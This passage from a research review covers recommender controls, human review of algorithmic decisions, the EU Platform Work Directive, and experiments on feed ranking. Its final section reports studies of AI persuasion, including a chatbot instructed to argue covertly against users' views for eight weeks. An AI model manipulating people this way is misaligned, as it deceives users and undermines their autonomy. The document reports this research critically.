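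Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, the dislike button 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. YouTube replied that its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. If so, the controls did roughly what the company intended, but many people who used them presumably wanted something else.

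A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024) by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, got a very different result. It used automated accounts that each watched many videos on one topic and then used one method to try to get rid of the topic. On the home page, clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations on average. Neither watching nor clicking had much effect on the recommendations beside a video.

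YouTube may have improved the button between the two audits, but the audits also tested different things. The automated accounts had one interest and rejected it repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they wanted to and watched whatever they liked. Mozilla's audit probably shows what the button did for most people, and the later audit probably shows what it can do for a very persistent user.

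Evidence from other platforms is less precise, including the European Commission's complaint about TikTok's "not interested" option. In *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several research and campaign groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged 30 ineffective or no longer available and only eight fully effective. Meta called the report misleading. Many of these tools limit who can contact teenagers or what teenagers can search for, so the results are weak evidence about ranking in particular.

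A control can also work at first and then reset without the user changing it. Facebook and Instagram offer a feed without profiling, as the Digital Services Act requires, but users had to look for it, and the apps returned to the profiled feed after users closed them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over this. On 2 October 2025, a judge in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep a user's choice until the user changes it. The judge considered the automatic return a dark pattern, a design that steers people away from what they would otherwise choose. Meta faced penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, if it didn't comply.

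The judge seems right that persistence is part of the choice. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would otherwise have to choose the same feed 3,650 times a year. But this was a preliminary ruling, made quickly because of the Dutch elections later that month, and Meta appealed. The remedy also lets people avoid the profile but not change it, so a user who wants a personalised feed with fewer quarrels in it gains nothing.

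### When nobody has time

Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Most of those who knew about it had used it. For them, the next question is how much work they should have to do to make the system's model of them accurate.

People can be good at finding mistakes when they are given time to look for them. Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues (2026), in *Graphing the Everyday*, had 16 people describe their daily routine to a voice assistant so it could find a good time to suggest a walk. The software turned each description into a graph of events, places and free periods. The researchers then showed people the graph and a written summary and asked them to look for errors.

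Participants found many errors. Of the 221 remarks that the researchers classified, 20 concerned missing information, 20 the wrong order of events, 16 wrong times, and 12 duplicates, such as an "office" and a "workplace" that were the same building. One participant had said they started studying at 2pm, but the graph showed free time from 2pm to 6pm, so an assistant acting on it would have interrupted them every afternoon.

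These are counts of remarks, so one careful person could account for several, and nobody counted the errors that participants missed. Participants also couldn't edit the graph, so the study doesn't show whether corrections would have led to better suggestions. Some of the problems weren't errors in the graph, which could correctly show that a person is free at six even if they are too tired to walk.

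Jayasiriwardene and colleagues conclude that it would be deeply impractical to make everyday users correct an AI's memory by hand. They would prefer the assistant to check its understanding in conversation, for example by asking whether someone usually walks to the station at about eight. This is much less work for the user, but the assistant then chooses which of its conclusions the user can check.

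Editing may be worth the effort if it concerns things people care about. According to Sapkota and colleagues, 14 people spent a week with Tempo, which infers long-term goals from screenshots, and rated its statements of their goals from −3 to +3. Eighty percent of the ratings were 1 or higher, and participants felt they had more say than with simpler versions. A week is short, though, and people who volunteer for such a study are probably more patient than most.

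In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (November 2026), Khan, Ali and Huang built Spotme, an assistant that monitors a user's screen, speech, mouse and keyboard. Every 15 seconds it decides whether to stay silent, offer help or give it directly. Sixteen people used it for about 90 minutes in all while they explored public data on deaths caused by police. After trying the assistant, they inspected a record of its decisions, including decisions to stay silent, and then changed its settings.

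The software enforced people's settings. If someone turned off the microphone, it removed speech from the model's input. If someone allowed the assistant only to ask, a separate check blocked any direct help. People used the settings to make fine distinctions. Nine left the screen, microphone and mouse all available, but four of the nine still stopped the assistant from helping without permission.

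But some people began to change their behaviour so that the assistant could read it, which Khan and colleagues call "legibility work". One participant highlighted text on purpose because he knew the assistant tracked his clicks. Another started asking leading questions. Three more expected to do this kind of work if they turned off one of the inputs, and one of them thought having to click and scroll more deliberately would be tiring.

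People here worked to make themselves clear to the system, which is the reverse of what legibility is supposed to achieve. In a task like exploring data, that may change the result, because someone who clicks for the assistant's benefit may look at different things. The evidence is limited, since it comes from five of 16 people, only two of whom changed what they did. The study also required everyone to think aloud, and everyone saw the record before changing the settings, so without a comparison group it can't show whether inspection caused the extra work.

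Five participants also couldn't tell how the assistant drew conclusions from what it sensed. One saw that it had interpreted their behaviour as a sign of confusion and asked how it would know. For this person, the record contained all the data but didn't adequately explain the inferences.

### What would show real control

A convincing test would measure what the system does after people use the control, and would include a dummy control for comparison. Suppose a platform randomly divides willing users into three groups, and each group starts with 20 unwanted posts in every 100. After a month the results are:

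| Group | Unwanted posts per 100 |
|---|---|
| Dummy button | 17 |
| Working button | 9 |
| Working button and a display of the profile | 8 |

Of the eleven unwanted posts per 100 that disappeared, three would have gone anyway, so the working button removed eight. The display removed only one more. In this invented result people have real control, but very little of it comes from seeing the model. If the last figure were 3 instead of 8, the display would be worth most of the effort designers put into it.

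The test should count everyone who had access to the control, including people who never used it. If users start with similar numbers of unwanted posts, a button that removes 80% of them for the 2% of users who press it removes only 1.6% of unwanted posts overall. The test should also run long enough to show whether the control's effect wears off or its setting resets, and record how many minutes people spend using the control.

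Researchers could test an assistant by giving two copies the same request and changing one inference about the user in one copy. If Helen, the accountant whose assistant left out senior posts, tells it to ignore both of its inferences about her, those posts should reappear. The rest of her results should stay much the same, and the change should still hold the next time she looks for a job.

Mozilla's experiment comes closest to this standard, because it used random groups, included a button that did nothing and counted real recommendations. But its volunteers never saw what YouTube had inferred about them. Instagram would now be a good place to run the full version. In December 2025 it began showing American users the topics it had inferred they like in Reels, its short videos, and letting them change the list. Meta could show some users the list without letting them change it, let others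 reject topics without seeing the list, and compare the videos each group is then shown.

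## Whether human reviewers correct machine errors

Even if a person can't change a system's results by editing its model of her, she may be able to ask a human reviewer to change a result. Whether review makes the results more accurate depends on how many mistakes reviewers fix, how many they introduce, and which cases reach them.

### How people respond to a machine's answer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty software. He wanted agencies to produce evidence, before they started using a system, that their staff could oversee it.

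Later experiments mostly support his doubts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists were correct only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

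Training may not be enough to make reviewers catch a machine's errors. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors received a chatbot's advice on six written cases, and for one group the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group, although all the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The trial shows that bad advice did harm, but it doesn't show whether doctors would do better alone, because no group worked without advice.

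The European Commission's research service tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. Participants followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, perhaps because someone who sees one recommendation at a time can't easily notice that women are doing worse overall.

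Giving reviewers an explanation could make them less likely to correct a model's errors. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it was right.

Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of alerting reviewers to doubtful predictions. The software can withhold them or show them with a yellow warning flag. Both methods need a threshold for doubt, which the researchers measure using entropy. Entropy is 0 when a model is certain and 1 when it gives each of two outcomes a 50% chance. A threshold of 0.9, for example, would apply to every predicted probability between about 32% and 68%.

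Models tend to be less certain about people from groups that are rare in their data. If the software withholds its doubtful predictions, these people will more often wait for an unaided human decision, which may be unlawful discrimination in Britain. Sargeant and colleagues therefore prefer the yellow flag on legal grounds, but accept that it may not improve decisions.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused software to display some wrong risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff had the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's study had only the image that the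 AI supposedly analysed. A plausible explanation is that reviewers catch errors mainly when they have information of their own.

### Reviewing everything or only what people contest

Suppose software gets 5% of 10,000 cases wrong, and reviewers correct 40% of the wrong results they see but change 3% of the right ones to wrong ones. The table compares a review of all 10,000 cases with a review of 1,000 cases that people have contested, 30% of which are wrong. All these rates are invented.

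| | Review of all cases | Review of contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong before review | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong results fixed | 200 | 120 |
| Right results spoiled | 285 | 21 |
| Wrong after review | 585 | 201 |
| Accuracy among these cases | falls from 95% to 94.15% | rises from 70% to 79.9% |

The same reviewers lower accuracy by 0.85 percentage points in the first column and raise it by 9.9 points in the second. When almost all results are right, even a careful reviewer has far more chances to spoil one than to fix one. Review reduces the number of errors only if the share of wrong results among the cases reviewed is higher than

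spoil rate ÷ (fix rate + spoil rate) = 0.03 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 7%

This also explains why review added errors in the earlier example of housing appeals. For review to avoid adding errors overall, almost 16% of the appealed decisions had to be wrong, but only 15% were.

The calculation is a strong argument against making people check every result, and a fairly strong one for review on request. But review can add errors and still do good if it prevents the more harmful ones, as in the housing example. Reviewers should also correct a larger share of errors in contested cases if the person objecting supplies a fact the software didn't have.

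But review on request leaves many errors in place. Of the 500 wrong results, 200 belong to people who never objected, and the reviewers miss another 180. The reviewers also introduce 21 new errors, so 401 people end up with a wrong result.

### Starting a review and winning one

Contested cases will contain more errors than uncontested ones only if people can tell, at least roughly, when a result is wrong. Researchers often recommend giving people a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as €5,000 more income. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) find that such explanations often don't help people object.

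In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debts are too high for her income, but the record is out of date. She can spot the mistake if the explanation happens to include the limit on debts, because she will see that she is already below it, but not if it only describes some other change that would also have got her the mortgage. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

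Discrimination is harder to detect. A model might reject a woman from an ethnic minority but select a white man with the same application for interview. If it would still reject her after a change to only her sex or only her ethnicity, she would find the discrimination only by testing both changes together. As with the assistant's inferences about Helen, there are soon too many combinations to try. The company also chooses which explanation to give her, and it has little reason to choose one she could use against it.

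Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. The triggering standard requires evidence of a serious possibility of error to start a review. The overturn standard requires evidence strong enough to reverse the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues calculate a minimum risk that a bank's model gets an individual applicant's case wrong. A bank could usually have trained many equally good models by varying arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training. Suppose 100 such models assess the same applicant, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve. Whichever answer her data support, at least 30 of the models are wrong. A bank that picks one of them arbitrarily therefore runs at least a 30% risk of getting her case wrong.

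That is well above the 7% at which the invented reviewers start to do more good than harm, so her case seems worth reviewing. But it doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake, since 70 equally good models give the same result. To win, she would need further evidence, such as proof that the bank had used someone else's debts in its decision.

Most people could not get a review if the law required this proof at the start, because the operator holds most of the evidence. It seems better to let people start a review with weak evidence and require stronger evidence to reverse the result. If weak evidence were enough for a reversal, reviewers might reverse every doubtful refusal, including many correct ones.

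Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model "what if" questions themselves, but only a limited number, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. They also suggest providing case workers, who know which questions are worth asking. One of their examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who failed employers' personality tests. A case worker could have suggested asking whether a better test score would have got him an interview. Case workers would be expensive, and Huang and Grote don't say how much cost is acceptable.

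### What a working right to review needs

Suppose a delivery platform wrongly suspends a courier for fraud. He needs to know about the suspension and have enough information to object. The reviewer needs the authority to reinstate him and enough time to look at his case. The answer has to come before he loses his flat, and it has to include a remedy.

The platform also has to correct its model of him. If it restores his account but keeps the fraud score that caused the suspension, the software may suspend him again next week. It may also treat his two weeks without deliveries as a sign that he is unreliable.

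The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), comes closer to providing all of this than Article 22 of the GDPR does. Like Article 86 of the AI Act, it also covers decisions that software only supports.

| Element | What the Directive requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect | Written reasons for every small change in the jobs a worker is offered |
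| Information | The main factors and their relative importance, and a contact person who can discuss the decision | A way to test what would have changed the result |
| Reviewer | Overseers with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and protection from dismissal for doing so | A minimum time per case, or a rule that someone new must handle the review |
| Deadline | A written, substantiated reply within two weeks of the request | Reinstatement while the worker waits |
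| Remedy | Correction within two weeks of the original decision, or compensation if correction is impossible | Automatic payment of lost earnings |
| The system | Changes to the software, or an end to its use, if needed to prevent similar decisions | A duty to look for other workers with the same problem after each successful complaint |

The Directive requires a human to decide on suspensions and account closures, which is a stronger protection than a right to review afterwards. But the human may still be following a recommendation from software, in which case automation bias could affect both the first decision and the review, particularly if the same person does both.

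The deadline for correcting a suspension can fall before the deadline for replying to a request for review. Suppose a platform suspends the courier on 1 March and he asks for a review on 6 March. The platform has until 20 March to reply, but if the suspension violated his rights, it must correct the decision by 15 March. A platform that waits for complaints will therefore often miss the deadline for correction. Perhaps this will encourage platforms to check suspensions before anyone complains.

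If he normally earns €400 a week, a two-week suspension costs him €800, which he won't get back through reinstatement alone. He would have to claim it under a separate right to redress, which includes compensation. Several other rules should make that claim easier. A union can act for him, a court can order the platform to disclose confidential evidence, and the platform can't dismiss him for complaining. Data protection authorities can also fine the platform up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

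The articles on explanation and review don't apply to "business users", an EU term for people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online platform as part of their trade. A platform could argue that its self-employed drivers fit this description. If so, the rule that a human must decide on suspensions would still cover them, but they would have to seek a review under other laws.

Individual review also does little about a bad rule. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, recall that a court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders. Its system gave riders who had missed work less access to shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike. A reviewer who checked one rider's record would have found that he had missed the shift. The Directive addresses such rules separately, by requiring platforms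 to evaluate the effects of their systems with workers' representatives at least every two years.

The threat of suspension can also influence workers who are never suspended and so have no suspension to contest. Drivers told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

### Few countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the Directive. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published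 a draft.

Some national laws may also be weaker than workers hoped. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour protections (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). On the day of the deadline for implementing the directive, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

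About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. In most member states they still have to rely mainly on the GDPR and older national laws when software suspends them, and the Uber cases show how slow legal challenges under them can be.

### Uber, Ola and symbolic review

In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's claim that its staff investigated suspected fraud before it closed drivers' accounts. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It ruled that the decisions were solely automated because Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in them, and it noted that the drivers hadn't had a chance to give their side.

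In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola to tell drivers more about its automated systems, including a score that estimated how likely each driver was to commit fraud. Neither company could withhold everything as a trade secret.

These rulings put the burden on the company to show what its reviewers did. To meet it, a company could record how long each reviewer spent on a case, what evidence they opened and how often they disagreed with the software. These records wouldn't prove that a review was good, but a company would struggle to show that its reviews were meaningful if its team approved 1,000 suspensions in a row after 20 seconds on each.

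Winning in court didn't give the drivers a quick remedy either. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully with the appeal ruling.

The French drivers' complaint, which led to the Dutch fine in August 2026, took even longer. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, dates the complaint to 2020, six years before the fine. The Platform Work Directive, by comparison, allows two weeks for a reply. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). According to the EDPB's official summary, Uber has since stopped the violations. The courts may still disagree with the regulator when they hear Uber's appeal.

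### Why appeal figures mislead

The largest set of figures on appeals comes from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans. These plans often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment. In 2024 they fully or partly denied about 4.1 million requests, according to KFF, an American health research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 81% of those they reconsidered.

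About four in five appeals succeeded, but this doesn't give the error rate for all denials, because only 11.5% of denials were appealed. Successful appeals make up about 9% of all denials (0.115 × 0.81). Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial that the insurers upheld was right, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98%, if all of them were wrong.

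A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of how many are wrong. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a study of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers checked a sample of them, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found that about 13% of the denied requests for approval met Medicare's coverage rules. That rate still affects a lot of people, but it is far lower than the share of successful appeals suggests.

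The difference is partly because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, especially if their doctor helps them. Another reason is that an appeal can succeed because the doctor has now sent a missing document, in which case the insurer may have been right to deny the original request. These figures also cover all denials, including those made without software, so they can't show how often algorithms make mistakes.

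The figures for online platforms have similar problems. The Digital Services Act lets users challenge removed posts and suspended accounts before independent dispute bodies, whose decisions don't bind the platforms. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Platforms make millions of such decisions, so the people who went to a dispute body were a tiny and unusual minority.

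A reversal also means different things at different bodies. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of about 1,500 cases. But those reversals included cases that users won by default because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. Default decisions are a sensible way to press platforms to cooperate, but the Centre made them without establishing that the platform was wrong.

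Reversal rates can also understate error rates. The invented reviewers who saw 1,000 contested cases corrected 120 wrong results and overturned 21 right ones, so they reversed 14.1% of the cases. The true error rate among those cases was 30%. An operator that published the reversal rate as its error rate would have reported less than half the true rate.

A survey can include people who never appealed. Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those workers had later been cleared. This suggests that wrongful deactivations are common, but the workers were describing their own cases and may not be typical.

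Operators could produce better figures at modest cost. A platform could draw 500 suspensions at random, whether or not anyone had contested them, and have people review them. The reviewers would not know what the software had recommended and would have time to contact the workers. If they judged 65 of the suspensions to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 13%, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. To allow for the reviewers' own mistakes, the platform could include some cases in which it already knows the right answer.

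## Whether influence nobody sees can be measured

Reviewers can judge a random sample of suspensions because each suspension is an event with a file. A feed that gradually changes what someone buys or believes produces no such event, and that person is badly placed to notice the change. Ruth never sees the feed she would have had if the engineers had left the share weight at 1. If she grows gloomier about her council during the spring, either the quarrels at the top of her feed or the council itself might be the cause.

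People notice little even when they know that someone may be altering their feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a study from the summer of 2024 of 1,256 American volunteers who had installed software that could reorder their X feeds. According to the study's 2024 preprint, 74.2% of the participants, including some whose feeds had stayed the same, said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience. Others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that users basically couldn't notice the reordering.

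### Comparing groups

Nobody can show Ruth the feed she would otherwise have had, but researchers can test a different feed on people like her. They divide a large number of users into two groups at random, change the feed of one group, and compare the groups' averages afterwards. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences. If the gap between their averages is larger than chance can plausibly explain, the change to the feed probably caused it.

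Researchers often state such differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. If people's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is two points. Small effects require very large trials. A common rule of thumb, which gives a trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect, is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

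Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600 people in each group, and detecting one of 0.03 takes nearly 18,000. Researchers can use fewer if they ask people the same questions before the trial and adjust for the answers.

The operator can run such a trial most easily, since it controls the feed and has millions of users to divide. Outsiders have to work around it in one of these ways:

- They can pay people to use a particular setting, but only if the platform offers that setting.
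- They can reorder a feed with a browser extension, as Piccardi and colleagues did. Their software intercepted the posts X sent, had a language model score them, and displayed them in a new order. But participants had to use X in a browser instead of the phone app, and the researchers could add only posts that X had already sent to other participants.
- They can ask users to donate a record of what they saw. This shows what the system recommended to real people, but not what it would have recommended under other settings.
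- They can create test accounts, like the automated ones that researchers used on YouTube and TikTok, but nobody can measure how a feed affects the sleep or opinions of an account with no person behind it.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments on feeds took place during the 2020 American election, when Meta and outside academics tested several changes on consenting users.

The chronological-feed experiment by Guess and colleagues lasted three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people with the chronological feed saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook. But they did not become significantly more or less polarised, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). In another experiment Iyer summarises, researchers removed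 all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut untrustworthy news by more than half, again without a significant effect on polarisation.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. For three months, the researchers reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% for some of the study's 23,377 users. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

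In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to stay off the platform they used. Some received $150 for six weeks away, and the others received $25 for one week. The effects on polarisation and voter turnout were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Donald Trump, but this result didn't meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

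These experiments are good evidence that changing an individual person's feed for a few weeks or months in late 2020 had little effect on their political attitudes. They are weaker evidence about feeds in general, partly because the participants were unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million users to join the study of leaving Facebook, and fewer than two in a thousand were included in the main analysis.

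Meta was also changing the feed while the researchers studied it. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues, whose comparison group was using that feed, had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in it than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during this period, so the emergency changes may account for much of the algorithm's apparent advantage. The public still doesn't know when Meta made most of these changes.

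Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Both judgements seem fair, because an operator can influence which questions researchers ask without falsifying the results.

### Reordering X without the company's help

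Piccardi and colleagues did not need X's permission to run their experiment. They looked for posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, they spent a week moving these posts far down one group's feeds and adding about 11 more a day to another group's. Each group had its own comparison group.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. The true effects could therefore be close to zero or about twice the estimates. The researchers compare the changes to roughly three years of growth in American partisan hostility, which may exaggerate their importance. They surveyed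 people the day after the trial, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more of both. These differences were no longer significant in the final survey. The researchers found no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and shared posts. An operator that tracked only clicks and shares might therefore have run either version of the feed without noticing its effect on people's mood.

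### When switching off doesn't undo switching on

In the most important recent experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The experiment began in the summer of 2023, and its main sample was 4,965 people. Before the trial, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching in both directions.

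| Effect, in standard deviations | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of followed accounts that belong to conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 (not significant) |

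Switching the algorithm on moved political views by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), but switching it off had almost no effect. For example, switching it on made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable.

Gauthier and colleagues explain this mainly by changes in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow them. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so it keeps showing those activists after the algorithm is off. To test this explanation, the researchers looked at what people's chronological feeds would contain at the end of the trial. The feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm would have had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

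This explanation is convincing but not certain, because no group switched the algorithm on and then off during the trial. Most people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may react differently from everyone else. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar differences, but couldn't adjust for personality.

If the explanation is right, the 2020 experiments on feed ranking may have missed lasting effects, because they began with people who had used the algorithm for years. The remedy that European law now offers, a feed without profiling, would also be less effective. The Dutch ruling against Meta lets people keep their choice of feed, but it doesn't remove the accounts they followed earlier because of recommendations. If someone follows 100 accounts and six months of recommendations lead her to follow 25 more, a fifth of the accounts in her new feed are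 there because of the old algorithm.

A better remedy would include a list of the accounts she followed after a recommendation and a quick way to unfollow them. She may now like some of them, so the platform shouldn't remove them without asking. Offering new users the choice of feeds before the algorithm has recommended anything would avoid much of the problem.

### AI that argues with people it knows something about

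A chatbot can influence people more directly, by arguing with them. Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Some opponents received information about the participant, which Grollier (2026), in *When Personalisation Becomes Manipulation*, lists as gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

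When GPT-4 had this information and the AI and human debaters were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The odds were therefore 0.644 ÷ 0.356 ≈ 1.81, or 81% better than even. The confidence interval for that 81% runs from 26% to 161%, so GPT-4 might be more persuasive in about 56% to 72% of such debates.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-4 without the personal information also did better than people, but not significantly (p = 0.31). A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 31% of the time even if the two were equally persuasive. A significant result with the information and a non-significant one without it don't show that the two versions of GPT-4 differed from each other, so they don't establish that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

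Larger studies suggest that personal information adds little to a model's persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models in experiments with 76,977 people for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, and both had larger effects than personalisation. The same methods made the models less accurate.

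*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to people's personality or values have sometimes done better than generic ones, but the evidence is still mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals, and personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of them. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so a persuader may do better with no profile than with a faulty one.

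These studies mostly concern single messages or conversations, whereas an assistant with a memory talks to the same person for months. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Depending on the group, the chatbot had access to the person's earlier conversations, their answers to a long survey, or no information about them. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed. Personalisation didn't significantly speed up either change, or make people accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

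*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the most realistic test so far. The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. In one group, for eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. Some people in the other groups had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by one percentage point and the single conversation by 21.

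One reason is that the chatbot found few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people whose earlier chats offered more openings heard the arguments more often, yet their views changed no more than other people's.

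On five-point scales, the group's members also rated the chatbot about 0.13 points more intent on persuading them and 0.12 points more biased than people with the ordinary version did. No single user could conclude anything from a difference that small, but the average of many users' ratings revealed the hidden instruction.

Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot restrained, tested one policy and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might persuade people more effectively. Their result is also less reassuring about assistants that choose things for people. Joel's assistant cost him €120 by putting the partner's lenses first, without having to change his opinion of contact lenses.

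### What short trials of individuals miss

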